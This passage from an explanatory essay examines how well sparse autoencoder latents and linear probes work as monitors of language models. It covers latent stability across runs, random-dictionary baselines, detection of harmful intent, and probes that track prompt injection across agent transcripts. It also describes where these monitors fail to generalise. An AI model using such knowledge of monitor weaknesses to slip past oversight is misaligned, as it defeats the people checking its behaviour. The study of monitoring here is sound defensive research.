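Within one dictionary, firing frequency predicted stability only weakly. For the SAEs with a budget of 64, its AUROC was 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. A latent's average strength when active did better, at 0.78. The best single predictor, at 0.82, was how close a latent's direction was to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. So similarity between latents isn't always a bad sign, although $c_{\text{dec}}$ counts it as one. The two measures can both be useful because $c_{\text{dec}}$ covers all pairs of latents and the neighbour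 measure covers only close ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fire less often than stable ones and tend to respond to a narrow range of words. They also matter much less for reconstruction and next-token prediction, even compared with stable latents of similar frequency. But Paulo and Belrose found that latents without a counterpart in another run were often easy to interpret, so each run probably misses some interpretable features. An operator therefore can't assume that a latent with a clear explanation will reappear after retraining.

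Most of these comparisons are between directions, whereas an alarm depends on when the latent fires. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that runs can learn fairly similar dictionaries and still produce different codes for the same input. This was a minor problem for the stable latents on Pythia. At budgets of 64 and 128, Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of these latents and those of their counterparts.

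The share of latents that count as recovered also depends on the matching rule. Lim and colleagues allow several latents to match the same one in another run. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also reports a stricter count, which pairs latents one to one and requires both their encoder and decoder directions to agree. Percentages from different papers are so hard to compare for this reason. Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that low agreement is not inevitable, because careful choices of architecture and training can make SAEs highly consistent.

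Changing the budget can replace features as well. In *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025) measured "identity consistency", the share of features from an SAE with a budget of 50 that have a close match in SAEs with larger budgets. This share fell rapidly as the budget grew in ordinary SAEs, but held steady in a new design that also records where in an image each feature appears. These SAEs worked directly on images rather than on a model's activations, so the rate of loss may differ in language models.

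### Can a random dictionary pass the tests?

If an SAE with random parts scores as well as a trained one, a high score is weak evidence that training found real features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B with three restricted SAEs:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change, but the SAE learns when each latent fires.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction starts out random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point.
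- **Frozen encoder:** what each latent responds to is random, and the SAE learns only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

With BatchTopK and an L0 of 160, the soft-frozen version had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. It also did about as well at changing specific facts in the model's output. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the usual tests doesn't show that an SAE has found meaningful features, though they call their results "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

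The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it sounds, because a limit of 0.8 still allows a lot of learning. If a latent's random starting direction $r$ is perpendicular to a real feature $f$, the direction $0.8r+0.6f$ is within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to $f$, not far below the 0.7 that counts as a match between training runs.

The frozen encoder is the most relevant comparison for monitoring, because an alarm depends on when a latent fires. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on an interpretability test where guessing would score 0.5. So training seems to make firing patterns easier to interpret.

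But the frozen encoder did surprisingly well when Korznikov and colleagues picked the best single latent for predicting a labelled property. At an L0 of 225, its accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.70 for both the frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a property by chance. This weakens the evidence that an L0 of around 200 is correct, because that evidence relies partly on a similar probing test. Probing performance could peak there even if many of the latents don't correspond to real features.

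Other tests separate trained SAEs from random ones more clearly. When Klotz and colleagues replaced their trained SAEs with an untrained one, the match with human labels dropped and the response to edited images fell almost to zero, but the monosemanticity score used in several of the image studies hardly changed. Klotz and colleagues didn't try a soft-frozen SAE, which would be a harder test because training can still adjust its latents.

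## Do sparse features work better than other detectors in practice?

An operator who has labelled examples of harmful requests doesn't need an SAE to build an alarm. The usual alternative is a linear probe, a classifier trained on the model's raw activations. It gives each activation vector $x$ a score

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

and training sets $w$ and $b$ to separate the labelled examples as well as possible. A sparse probe works in the same way but reads only a few units. Gurnee and colleagues introduced sparse probing in 2023 to study neurons, and researchers now use it on SAE latents too.

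A fair test compares a single latent, a probe on a few latents and a linear probe on the full activations. If the probe on the full activations succeeds and the single latent fails, the probe on a few latents shows whether the SAE has spread the information over several of them.

A latent's score before its threshold is a weighted sum of the activations, just like a linear probe's score. The best possible linear probe therefore can't do worse than the best latent on the training data. Latents can outperform that probe only on new data, where the probe may fail because it has learned a pattern that matches the target only in the training data.

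Suppose that all the harmful prompts in the training data are instructions and all the harmless ones are questions. (Smith and colleagues found a similar flaw in an early version of their data.) Let $h$ be the direction for harmful intent and $q$ the direction for questions, both of length 1 and at right angles. A simple probe uses the difference between the average harmful prompt and the average harmless one, so $w = h - q$. It gives a harmful instruction a score of 1 and a harmless question a score of −1. But a harmful question gets

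$$(h-q)\cdot(h+q) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

and so does a harmless instruction, which contains neither direction. A latent that pointed along $h$ would get all four right. However, the labels give no reason to choose it over a latent for questions, since both separate the training data perfectly.

### Tests with labelled data

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical, using activations from Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared it with five ordinary methods trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive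 example above a random negative one.

To guard against chance matches, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries every method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and only then evaluates it on the test data. They tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test score. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

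SAE probes didn't improve average performance with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5% of the data. They also didn't beat logistic regression when some training labels were wrong.

The SAE probe often did worse than logistic regression on the eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example in language. One latent that fired on mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. An operator might well have chosen this latent, since it was selective and easy to describe.

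Among SAEs of the same width, sparser ones (those with a lower L0) also gave worse probes, which fits the evidence that a low L0 mixes features. Across eight SAE designs, newer ones did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the results, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for usefulness.

The comparison also depends on which tokens each detector can read. When every detector read only the last token, SAE probes won 2.2% of the time. Letting them use each latent's highest value over the whole prompt raised this to 19.6%. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the ordinary methods a probe that could read the whole prompt too:

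$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(v\cdot x_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{r\cdot x_t}}{\sum_u e^{r\cdot x_u}}$$

The direction $r$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ determines what the probe detects in each token. With this probe as an option, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

A weak baseline may explain why Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAE classifiers in their bioweapons work. They gave the competing classifier each raw activation's highest value over the prompt, which works poorly because a single raw activation rarely has a clear meaning. In 2025, Gallifant and colleagues also reported better results with SAE latents on safety-related datasets. The 2026 survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* cautions that how tokens are combined can't explain all the differences in these studies' results, because the studies also used different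 latents, classifiers and baselines.

Smith and colleagues focused on detecting harmful intent. The training data included disguised harmful requests and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous request contains. The final test deliberately used prompts from different sources, with different disguises. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on this test. Sparse probes with 5 to 20 latents came close to that score on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected from a good SAE.

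Some of the loss came from the SAE itself. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction can use every latent, so a limit on the number of latents can't explain its loss. Its AUROC was 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activations for familiar prompts, and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAE on chat data reduced the gap on unfamiliar prompts to 0.039. The SAE had evidently discarded information that the probe needed mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

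### Why might a few latents do worse?

The model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the linear probe combines many others. Alternatively, the feature may exist but the SAE has learned it badly. Results on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data at least partly support the second explanation, because linear probes beat SAE latents there even though every property is a single sparse feature by construction.

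The gap also appears outside language models. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted errors in estimated angles with an AUROC of 0.925, although no single latent passed the study's tests for that property.

Sparsity can also favour a simple cue over the concept it accompanies, as Ma, Liang and colleagues argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026). Suppose that a passage of step-by-step reasoning contains a cue, such as the word "wait", with a strength of 1 in one direction. The reasoning itself also has a total strength of 1, but spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, so each has a strength of 0.1. With an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best code for a component of strength $c$ is

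$$z = \max\left(c - \frac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right)$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.4, the cue keeps a value of 0.8 and all 100 parts of the reasoning drop to zero. A linear probe on the raw activations could still add up the 100 parts if they had the same signs in every passage. In the model that Ma and colleagues analyse, the signs vary between passages and the parts average out, so a linear probe might also rely on the cue.

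One study tested whether SAE latents that seem to detect reasoning can be activated by particular tokens alone. It selected the latents whose activity differed most between reasoning and other text, then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each latent into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the inserted tokens activated 45% to 90% of the latents. The test counts each latent's strongest response to several ways of inserting tokens, which raises these figures. Even so, the latents in sparse probes are often chosen by a similar difference in activity, so these probes could easily end up detecting particular tokens rather than the intended concept.

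*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that linear probes can fail on new combinations of concepts when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. SAEs also failed in the paper's small example, which had three variables with two active at a time. But sparse coding, which searches for the best sparse code separately for each input, recovered all three variables. So sparsity itself may not be the cause of the SAE's poor results.

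### What if labels are scarce, wrong or missing?

An operator looking for rare misbehaviour may have only a few examples of it but thousands of normal ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested detectors trained on 1 to 10 positive examples. For the five best detectors, using 1,750 normal emails instead of only as many as there were positive examples raised the average AUROC for spam by 0.045. In a test for dishonesty, using 340 negative examples raised it by 0.055. The benefit was less clear when they tested the spam detectors on text messages.

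The detectors included SAE probes that read 1,024 latents, so these probes were hardly sparse. On the spam task, the sparser SAE (L0 of 259) again worked less well than the denser one (L0 of 408). The difference in width may have contributed, since the sparser SAE had about 262,000 latents and the denser one had 16,384.

Latents may have an advantage when labels are wrong, because SAEs are trained without labels. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, a single latent for ungrammatical text was right more often than a probe on 128 latents, and that probe clearly beat logistic regression.

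However, this comparison favours detectors whose predictions differ from the labels. A detector that copied the labels would be wrong on every disputed sentence, while random guessing would be right on about half. The single latent and logistic regression were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse than logistic regression on those with correct labels.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objects that sparse probing doesn't test the main promise of SAEs. Marks argues that even a perfect decomposition of a model into concepts might not help a sparse probe generalise. Interpretability should help most when no available data isolates the property of interest. For instance, an operator with no harmful questions to train on could read the latents' descriptions and exclude the latent for questions.

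Marks and colleagues had used this approach to remove gender from a classifier of professions, without any labels that isolated gender. Deleting gendered words later worked on the same task, and Marks accepts this as a sign that the task was easier than expected. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind work, replied that people want to detect harmful intent, so a large performance gap between latents and linear probes still counts against SAEs.

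In a small test, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model use the descriptions of eight latents to rank them by relevance to the task and to the expected change in the data. On two tasks, keeping only the top latent raised AUROC on the changed data by 0.024 and 0.052, a small part of the loss. A third task seemed to need all eight latents. Descriptions can help remove a misleading latent, but removing it doesn't make the remaining latents respond to French.

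SAE latents look more competitive when the operator has no harmful examples at all. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, treated harmful text as an anomaly. They computed SAE codes for about 206,000 safe examples, grouped them into clusters, and kept the set $M$ of latents that fired most often. The score of a new text is its distance from the centre $\mu$ of the nearest cluster, measured on those latents alone:

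$$s = \sum_{j\in M} \lvert z_j - \mu_j\rvert$$

The table gives average results for this and other methods on the five larger models in the study.

| Method | What it reads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to cluster centre | The method's own encoding of the activations | 0.692 |
| Distance to cluster centre | All SAE latents | 0.806 |
| Distance to cluster centre | The most frequent SAE latents | 0.904 |
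| Error in reconstructing the activations | SAE latents selected by training for each cluster | 0.909 |
| Mixture of normal distributions | Raw activations | 0.903 |
| Linear probe trained on harmful examples | Raw activations | 0.986 |

Switching to SAE latents improved the clustering method considerably, but the mixture model did about as well without an SAE. The linear probe's lead is also larger than it appears from the AUROC figures. At thresholds that flagged 5% of safe text, the method in the fourth row caught 45% to 72% of harmful text, depending on the model, while the linear probe caught 90% to 96%.

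This method does nearly the opposite of choosing sparse latents. It keeps the latents that fire most often on safe text, so it would never include a latent that fired only on bioweapons requests. It detects harmful text by unusual activity in common latents. Chen and colleagues attribute their results to local sparsity, meaning that similar texts share a small set of active latents. But when they chose the most frequent latents separately for each cluster, which should exploit local sparsity more directly, the AUROC was only 0.790.

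The method using frequent latents performed badly on unfamiliar harmless text. When the researchers added two new harmless datasets to the test, its AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across six models. On three of the models it was below 0.5, so the method tended to rate harmless text as more suspicious than harmful text. Adjusting the scores within each cluster, using 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data, raised the AUROC to between 0.96 and 0.99, which beat the linear probe on four of the six models. However, this adjustment relied on labelled harmful examples and text from both new datasets.

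### Sparsity over time

An SAE encodes each token separately, so a latent can switch off while the subject of the text stays the same. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trace this to the training objective, which adds up a separate sparsity penalty for each token. In Bayesian terms, minimising that penalty amounts to assuming in advance that the codes $z_1,\dots,z_T$ for a text of $T$ tokens have the probability

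$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

where $R$ is the penalty on one token's code. A product with one factor per token treats the tokens as independent. Shuffling the recorded activations would leave the total loss unchanged, so training gives no reward for keeping a latent active from one token to the next.

Activations in language models are far from independent across tokens. Lubana and colleagues found that the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations. They also found that the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew as a text went on, whereas the SAE objective assumes that the typical number of active latents stays the same.

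They also prove that the set of active latents must change between some nearby activations when reconstruction error is low and the budget is no larger than the number of dimensions in which the activations vary locally. Suppose that activations can point in any direction in a plane, and that the SAE has a latent every 10 degrees but can use only one at a time. An activation at 4 degrees activates the latent at 0 degrees. If the next token's activation is at 6 degrees, it activates the latent at 10 degrees instead. The reconstruction error is only about 0.5% in both cases, but an alarm on the first latent stops firing after a turn of 2 degrees.

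The proof shows that such switches must occur somewhere, but not how often. They matter little for an alarm that uses a latent's highest value over a whole prompt, because a single firing is enough to trigger it, but they matter more when an operator needs to know whether a property is still present hundreds of tokens later.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, designed an SAE for this problem. They first showed that after an ordinary latent fires, the model's activations often remain shifted in its direction, for a time that varies greatly between latents. Their SAE therefore gives each latent its own memory:

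$$h_j(t) = a_j(t) + \lambda_j\,\bigl[h_j(t-1) - a_j(t)\bigr]$$

Here $a_j(t)$ is the latent's ordinary sparse activation on token $t$, and $h_j(t)$ is a running average, which the decoder uses to rebuild the model's activations. The persistence $\lambda_j$ lies between 0 and 0.999 and is unrelated to the penalty weight $\lambda$. Training sets it using reconstruction error alone, so it rises when a longer memory helps rebuild later activations. If the latent doesn't fire again, a fraction $\lambda_j^n$ of $h_j(t)$ remains after $n$ tokens. For $\lambda_j = 0.9$, 35% remains after ten tokens.

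Luo and colleagues tested these latents on prompt injection, in which an email or web page contains instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. They used a second model, Gemma 2 2B, as a monitor to read records of an agent doing banking, travel and office tasks. They included only attacks that had failed, so a detector couldn't succeed just by noticing a harmful action. For each kind of representation, they trained a linear probe at the last token of the untrusted text, then applied it up to 350 tokens later without retraining.

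Ordinary SAEs and the "fast" latents (the half with the lowest persistence) gave the strongest signals at the end of the untrusted text, but their accuracy fell towards chance further on. The "slow" latents (the 1% with the highest persistence) kept a clearer signal.

Memory alone probably doesn't explain the late signal. One of the slow latents in the Gemma SAE has a persistence of 0.918, so it keeps 1.4% of its value after 50 tokens and practically nothing after 350. If it is typical, the late signal must come mostly from slow latents firing again on later tokens. Luo and colleagues think both mechanisms contribute.

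The test also leaves out a simple alternative, which is to run an ordinary probe on every token and keep its highest score. This would preserve an early detection however long the agent took to act. Slow latents might still be better, because a long record would give the probe more chances to raise a false alarm.

L0 poorly describes this monitor's input, because about 22 latents fire on each token but 400 to 500 of the running averages are above zero at any time. Choosing latents by interpretability score would also have selected the wrong ones for long-range monitoring. On Gemma, fast latents scored 0.89 on average and slow ones 0.79, because the test is based on what activates a latent on individual tokens. Persistence was a better guide to lasting properties. When Luo and colleagues trained a probe to identify the current subject of a text, choosing the latents with the highest persistence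 worked nearly as well as choosing them using subject labels.

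## What does high kurtosis in a language model show?

In a language model, high kurtosis can come from a few activations that are huge whatever the text is about. By some measures, these make the model's raw activations, which linear probes read, look extremely sparse. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports an average kurtosis of 1,656 on the first token of a text in a GPT-2-style model with 1.4 billion parameters, compared with 3 for a normal distribution on the same scale. In visual cortex, researchers have treated far lower values as a sign of selective neurons.

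For each token, a transformer (the design behind most language models) keeps a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Each position in the list is a channel. In GPT-2, Llama and other models, a few channels hold values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Kaul and colleagues found that the same channels stand out on every text, and that their values are most extreme on the first token. These outlier channels are a problem for quantisation, which saves memory by storing numbers at low precision. One huge value stretches the scale so much that most others round to nearly the same number.

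A vector with ten channels shows what an outlier does to the sparsity scores:

$$(1,-1,1,-1,1,-1,1,-1,1,-1)$$

A vector of ten channel values, five equal to 1 and five equal to −1, has an excess kurtosis of −2 and a Hoyer sparseness of 0, the lowest possible score on both measures. If the first value rises from 1 to 20, excess kurtosis becomes 4.7 (the maximum for ten values is 5.1) and Hoyer sparseness becomes 0.80. L0, the number of nonzero values, is still 10. If the first channel is 20 on every token, an alarm on it would go off either always or never, and the other nine channels are unchanged. Kurtosis and Hoyer sparseness therefore rise sharply even though no channel has become a better detector.

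The outlier also makes different inputs look alike. Take a second token whose first channel is 20 and whose other nine channels all have the opposite signs. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is

$$\frac{20^2-9}{20^2+9}\approx0.96$$

### Which kurtosis?

Kaul and colleagues compute kurtosis over the channels of one token at one layer, then average over tokens and layers. They subtract the mean but don't subtract 3 at the end. This is a kind of population sparseness, because it describes one row of the activation matrix.

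He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, use a different formula. They first compute each channel's root mean square $s_j$ over all $N$ inputs, then compare the $K$ channels:

$$\text{Kurt}(Z)=\frac{\frac1K\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac1K\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2},\qquad s_j=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i z_{ij}^2}$$

The result ranges from 1, when all channels are equally large on average, to $K$, when only one channel is nonzero. Neither formula is the lifetime kurtosis used in neuroscience, which is computed for one unit across many inputs.

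Suppose a layer has 1,000 channels and processes 1,000 inputs, with exactly one channel active on each input. The active channel could be the same one every time or a different one each time. The table compares both cases with independent normal values.

| Measure | Same channel every time | Different channel every time | Independent normal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaul and colleagues, over channels for one token | 998 | 998 | about 3 |
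| He and colleagues, over average channel sizes | 1,000 | 1 | about 1 |
| Lifetime excess kurtosis of an active channel | undefined | 995 | about 0 |

The first case is useless for monitoring and the second is a perfectly selective code, but the formula used by Kaul and colleagues gives them the same score. The formula used by He and colleagues gives the useless case the higher score. Readers can therefore conclude little from a language model's published kurtosis unless they know which numbers it was calculated from.

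### Why outlier channels appear

Both studies trace outliers partly to the optimiser, the rule that updates a model's parameters during training. Most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which gives every parameter its own step size:

$$\Delta\theta_i=-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m_i$ is a running average of the parameter's gradient, $v_i$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_i}$ makes the step depend on the choice of coordinates. If the gradient for two parameters is $(1, 0.01)$, Adam's first step has the same size for both, so it moves along the diagonal. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes about $(0.71, 0.70)$. Adam again moves equally along both axes, but in the original coordinates this step is entirely along the first parameter.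 Plain gradient descent would take the same step with either set of axes.

Kaul and colleagues tested how the optimiser affects kurtosis by training GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70.5 with RMSProp, which, like Adam, scales each parameter's update separately. It was only 3.2 with plain gradient descent, but that model predicted text much worse even after training for eight times as long. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. It reduced kurtosis to 3.0 with almost no change in prediction error.

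OrthoAdam doesn't work alone, though. Attention lets each token draw information from earlier tokens, in shares that must add up to 1. When no earlier token is relevant, the shares still have to go somewhere, and most of them go to the first token, the only one that every token can attend to. Kaul and colleagues changed the formula for the shares by adding 1 to its denominator, which lets the total fall below 1. They call this softmax-1. In longer training runs at the same model size, the two changes affected different tokens:

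| Changes to training | Kurtosis on the first token | Kurtosis on later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| Softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| Both | 10.1 | 7.3 |

The type of normalisation also matters. These models rescale the whole hidden state by a single learned factor. In the shorter runs, giving each channel its own learned factor raised kurtosis from 3.0 to 380.9, even with OrthoAdam and softmax-1. So Adam's separate step sizes are an important cause of the outliers, but addressing that cause doesn't always remove the outliers.

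He et al. reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They found that lower learning rates and a larger $\epsilon$ both reduced outliers, and then tried SOAP, an optimiser that runs AdamW in a rotated basis learned during training. In a standard transformer with 125 million parameters, replacing AdamW with SOAP lowered kurtosis, by their measure, from 61.4 to 5.1 and slightly improved prediction. In a model with gated attention, kurtosis fell only from 28.8 to 16.7.

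They also built a transformer block without the usual normalisation layers. It scales down what each layer adds to the hidden state and stops attention from collapsing onto a single token. With AdamW, a 7-billion-parameter model using this block kept its kurtosis below 10, while the standard design went above 600. The two designs learned equally fast over 6 billion tokens, a short run for a model of that size. Combining the new block with SOAP gave a kurtosis of 1.2 in the small model, close to the minimum of 1.

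Outliers are also linked to how similar a layer's inputs look. If we scale the activation matrix $Z$ so that its average squared value is 1, then

$$N^2K\cdot\text{Kurt}(Z)+\sum_{j\ne k}(Z^\top Z)_{jk}^2=\sum_{i,l}(ZZ^\top)_{il}^2$$

When different inputs have similar hidden states, the right-hand side grows, so the left-hand side must grow too, through either higher kurtosis or stronger correlations between channels. In a standard model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the most extreme outliers reached a kurtosis of over 1,000, and the average correlation between its inputs rose above 0.8 at about the same point in training. An operator wants harmful and harmless inputs to look different, so high kurtosis of this kind would not be a good reason to trust a layer.

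### Muon and later models

Muon is a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. If the gradient matrix has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, Muon's step is approximately $UV^\top$, which has the same size in every direction. Rotating the coordinates by $Q$ turns the gradient into $QU\Sigma V^\top$ and the step into $QUV^\top$. The step rotates with the coordinates, so Muon has no built-in preference for particular channels.

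The evidence from pretraining fits this. *Advancing Model Refinement* (Sander, Jalaian and Dasari, 2026) reports that Park and colleagues (2025) found fewer outlier channels in models pretrained with Muon than with Adam. Sander and colleagues tried to extend the result to fine-tuning, but according to a correction notice, their training software had replaced both optimisers with AdamW, so their comparison provides no evidence about Muon.

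Switching to Muon after pretraining may be too late to remove activation outliers. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) continued training the image model SigLIP2 with Muon, and its outliers hardly shrank. They also found that the largest activations grew across three image models, from CLIP to SigLIP to SigLIP2. They attribute this growth to longer training with AdamW, but the models also differ in their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the optimiser or the length of training.

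The proposed mechanism is that a few directions in each weight matrix become too strong. At layer 9, the three strongest directions accounted for 99% of the largest activation in SigLIP2, compared with 19% in CLIP and 14% in SigLIP. The mechanism therefore explains the outliers in SigLIP2 much better than it explains the increase from CLIP to SigLIP.

### The same information in other coordinates

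A rotation can remove an outlier without removing any information. Take a hidden state with four channels and mix them as follows:

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}10\\2\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6\\4\\6\\4\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the vector by the matrix raises L0 from 2 to 4, lowers Hoyer sparseness from 0.82 to 0.04, and lowers excess kurtosis from −0.78 to −2. Multiplying by the same matrix again recovers the original vector, so the first multiplication loses no information.

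Kurtosis changes far more in a wide model. Kaul and colleagues analyse a vector with $D$ channels that hold independent standard normal values, plus an outlier of size $\alpha$ in one channel. Ignoring some small terms, its kurtosis is

$$\frac{D(\alpha^4+3D)}{(\alpha^2+D)^2}$$

With 1,024 channels and an outlier of 32, the kurtosis is about 257. A rotation that spreads the outlier evenly adds 1 to every channel and returns the kurtosis to 3. For very large $\alpha$, the formula approaches $D$, so a wider model can score higher just because it has more channels. This may partly explain why Kaul and colleagues found that kurtosis on later tokens rose from 78 to 352 as their models grew from 60 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

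A linear probe can compensate for a rotation exactly. If $Q$ is the rotation and $w$ the probe's weights, then $(Qw)\cdot(Qx)=w\cdot x$, so a probe with rotated weights gives every input the same score as before. Similarly, rotating an SAE's encoder and decoder leaves all its latents, its L0 and its reconstruction error unchanged. (Training might not find exactly the rotated dictionary, since SAEs are usually trained with Adam too.) But a rotation does change the output of an alarm that reads a single channel, because that channel now holds a mixture of the old ones.

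The 1.4-billion-parameter models support this argument at a larger scale. The model trained with OrthoAdam and softmax-1 had a first-token kurtosis of 3.1, compared with 1,656 for the model trained without them, and predicted text equally well. High kurtosis evidently wasn't necessary for representing the information needed to predict text. Kaul and colleagues tested prediction and quantisation, not interpretability, so probes or SAEs could still work better on one model than the other.

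### Why neurons are different

Rotating the hidden state need not change the model's output, because the layers can undo the rotation when they read from it. Rotating the neurons inside a layer can change the output, because the layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Suppose the function sets negative values to zero, so $(1,-1)$ becomes $(1,0)$. If we first turn the axes 45 degrees clockwise, the vector becomes $(1.41,0)$, which the function leaves unchanged. Turning the axes back then gives $(1,-1)$ instead of $(1,0)$. The model's computation therefore depends on the neurons' axes, so sparsity measured along them can reflect something the model does.

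Polysemanticity led many researchers to give up on individual neurons and train SAEs instead. Several studies from 2026 argue that they gave up too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents for tracing how a model produces an output. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. "Sparse" here means that few units matter for a behaviour, so a neuron can be active on most inputs and still belong to a small circuit.

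*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) attributes most apparent polysemanticity to poor tools, architectural flaws and a misreading of how neurons develop. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

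The 90% figure depends on whether weak activations are counted. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but it also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata estimates from small samples that, when only strong activations are considered, the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97%. This is the threshold problem again, because an operator who counted every weak activation would see the neuron respond to a much less coherent set of topics.

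A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons called experts. On each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. Prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

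A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Whether the larger models count as sparser therefore depends on which measure is used. The share is suited to comparing how selective the neurons are, while the number is closer to how much a person would have to read to understand one token.

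The 7.8% figure also leaves out an expert that processes every token, but with that expert included, the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Neurons in experts can look selective partly because the router chooses which tokens they process. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router had sent them. They looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering method grouped the same tokens, so much of the apparent selectivity came from grouping the tokens.

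### Two poles, two detectors

Cammarata's separation of positive and negative activations matters because most sparsity measures merge the two. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second signal that can be positive or negative. When the gate is open, the activation has the same sign as the second signal. The neuron adds a fixed direction to the hidden state if the activation is positive and subtracts it if the activation is negative, and adding and subtracting can have quite different meanings.

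Suppose that on 1,000 inputs, neuron D has the value 5 on ten French texts, −5 on ten pieces of code, and 0 on the rest. Neuron E has the value 5 on 15 inputs and 0 on the others.

| Measure | Neuron D, both signs | One pole of D | Neuron E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs with a non-zero value | 2% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Excess kurtosis | 47 | 95 | 62 |
| Hoyer sparseness | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Gini index | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.985 |

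E is sparser than D on all four measures when D's positive and negative values are counted together, but each pole of D is sparser than E when counted separately. An alarm for French based on the size of D's activation would have a precision of 0.5, while one that required a positive value would have a precision of 1. Counting only values above zero, as researchers usually do for SAE latents, would miss D's negative pole, which detects code. SAEs avoid this problem by using a separate latent for each sign.

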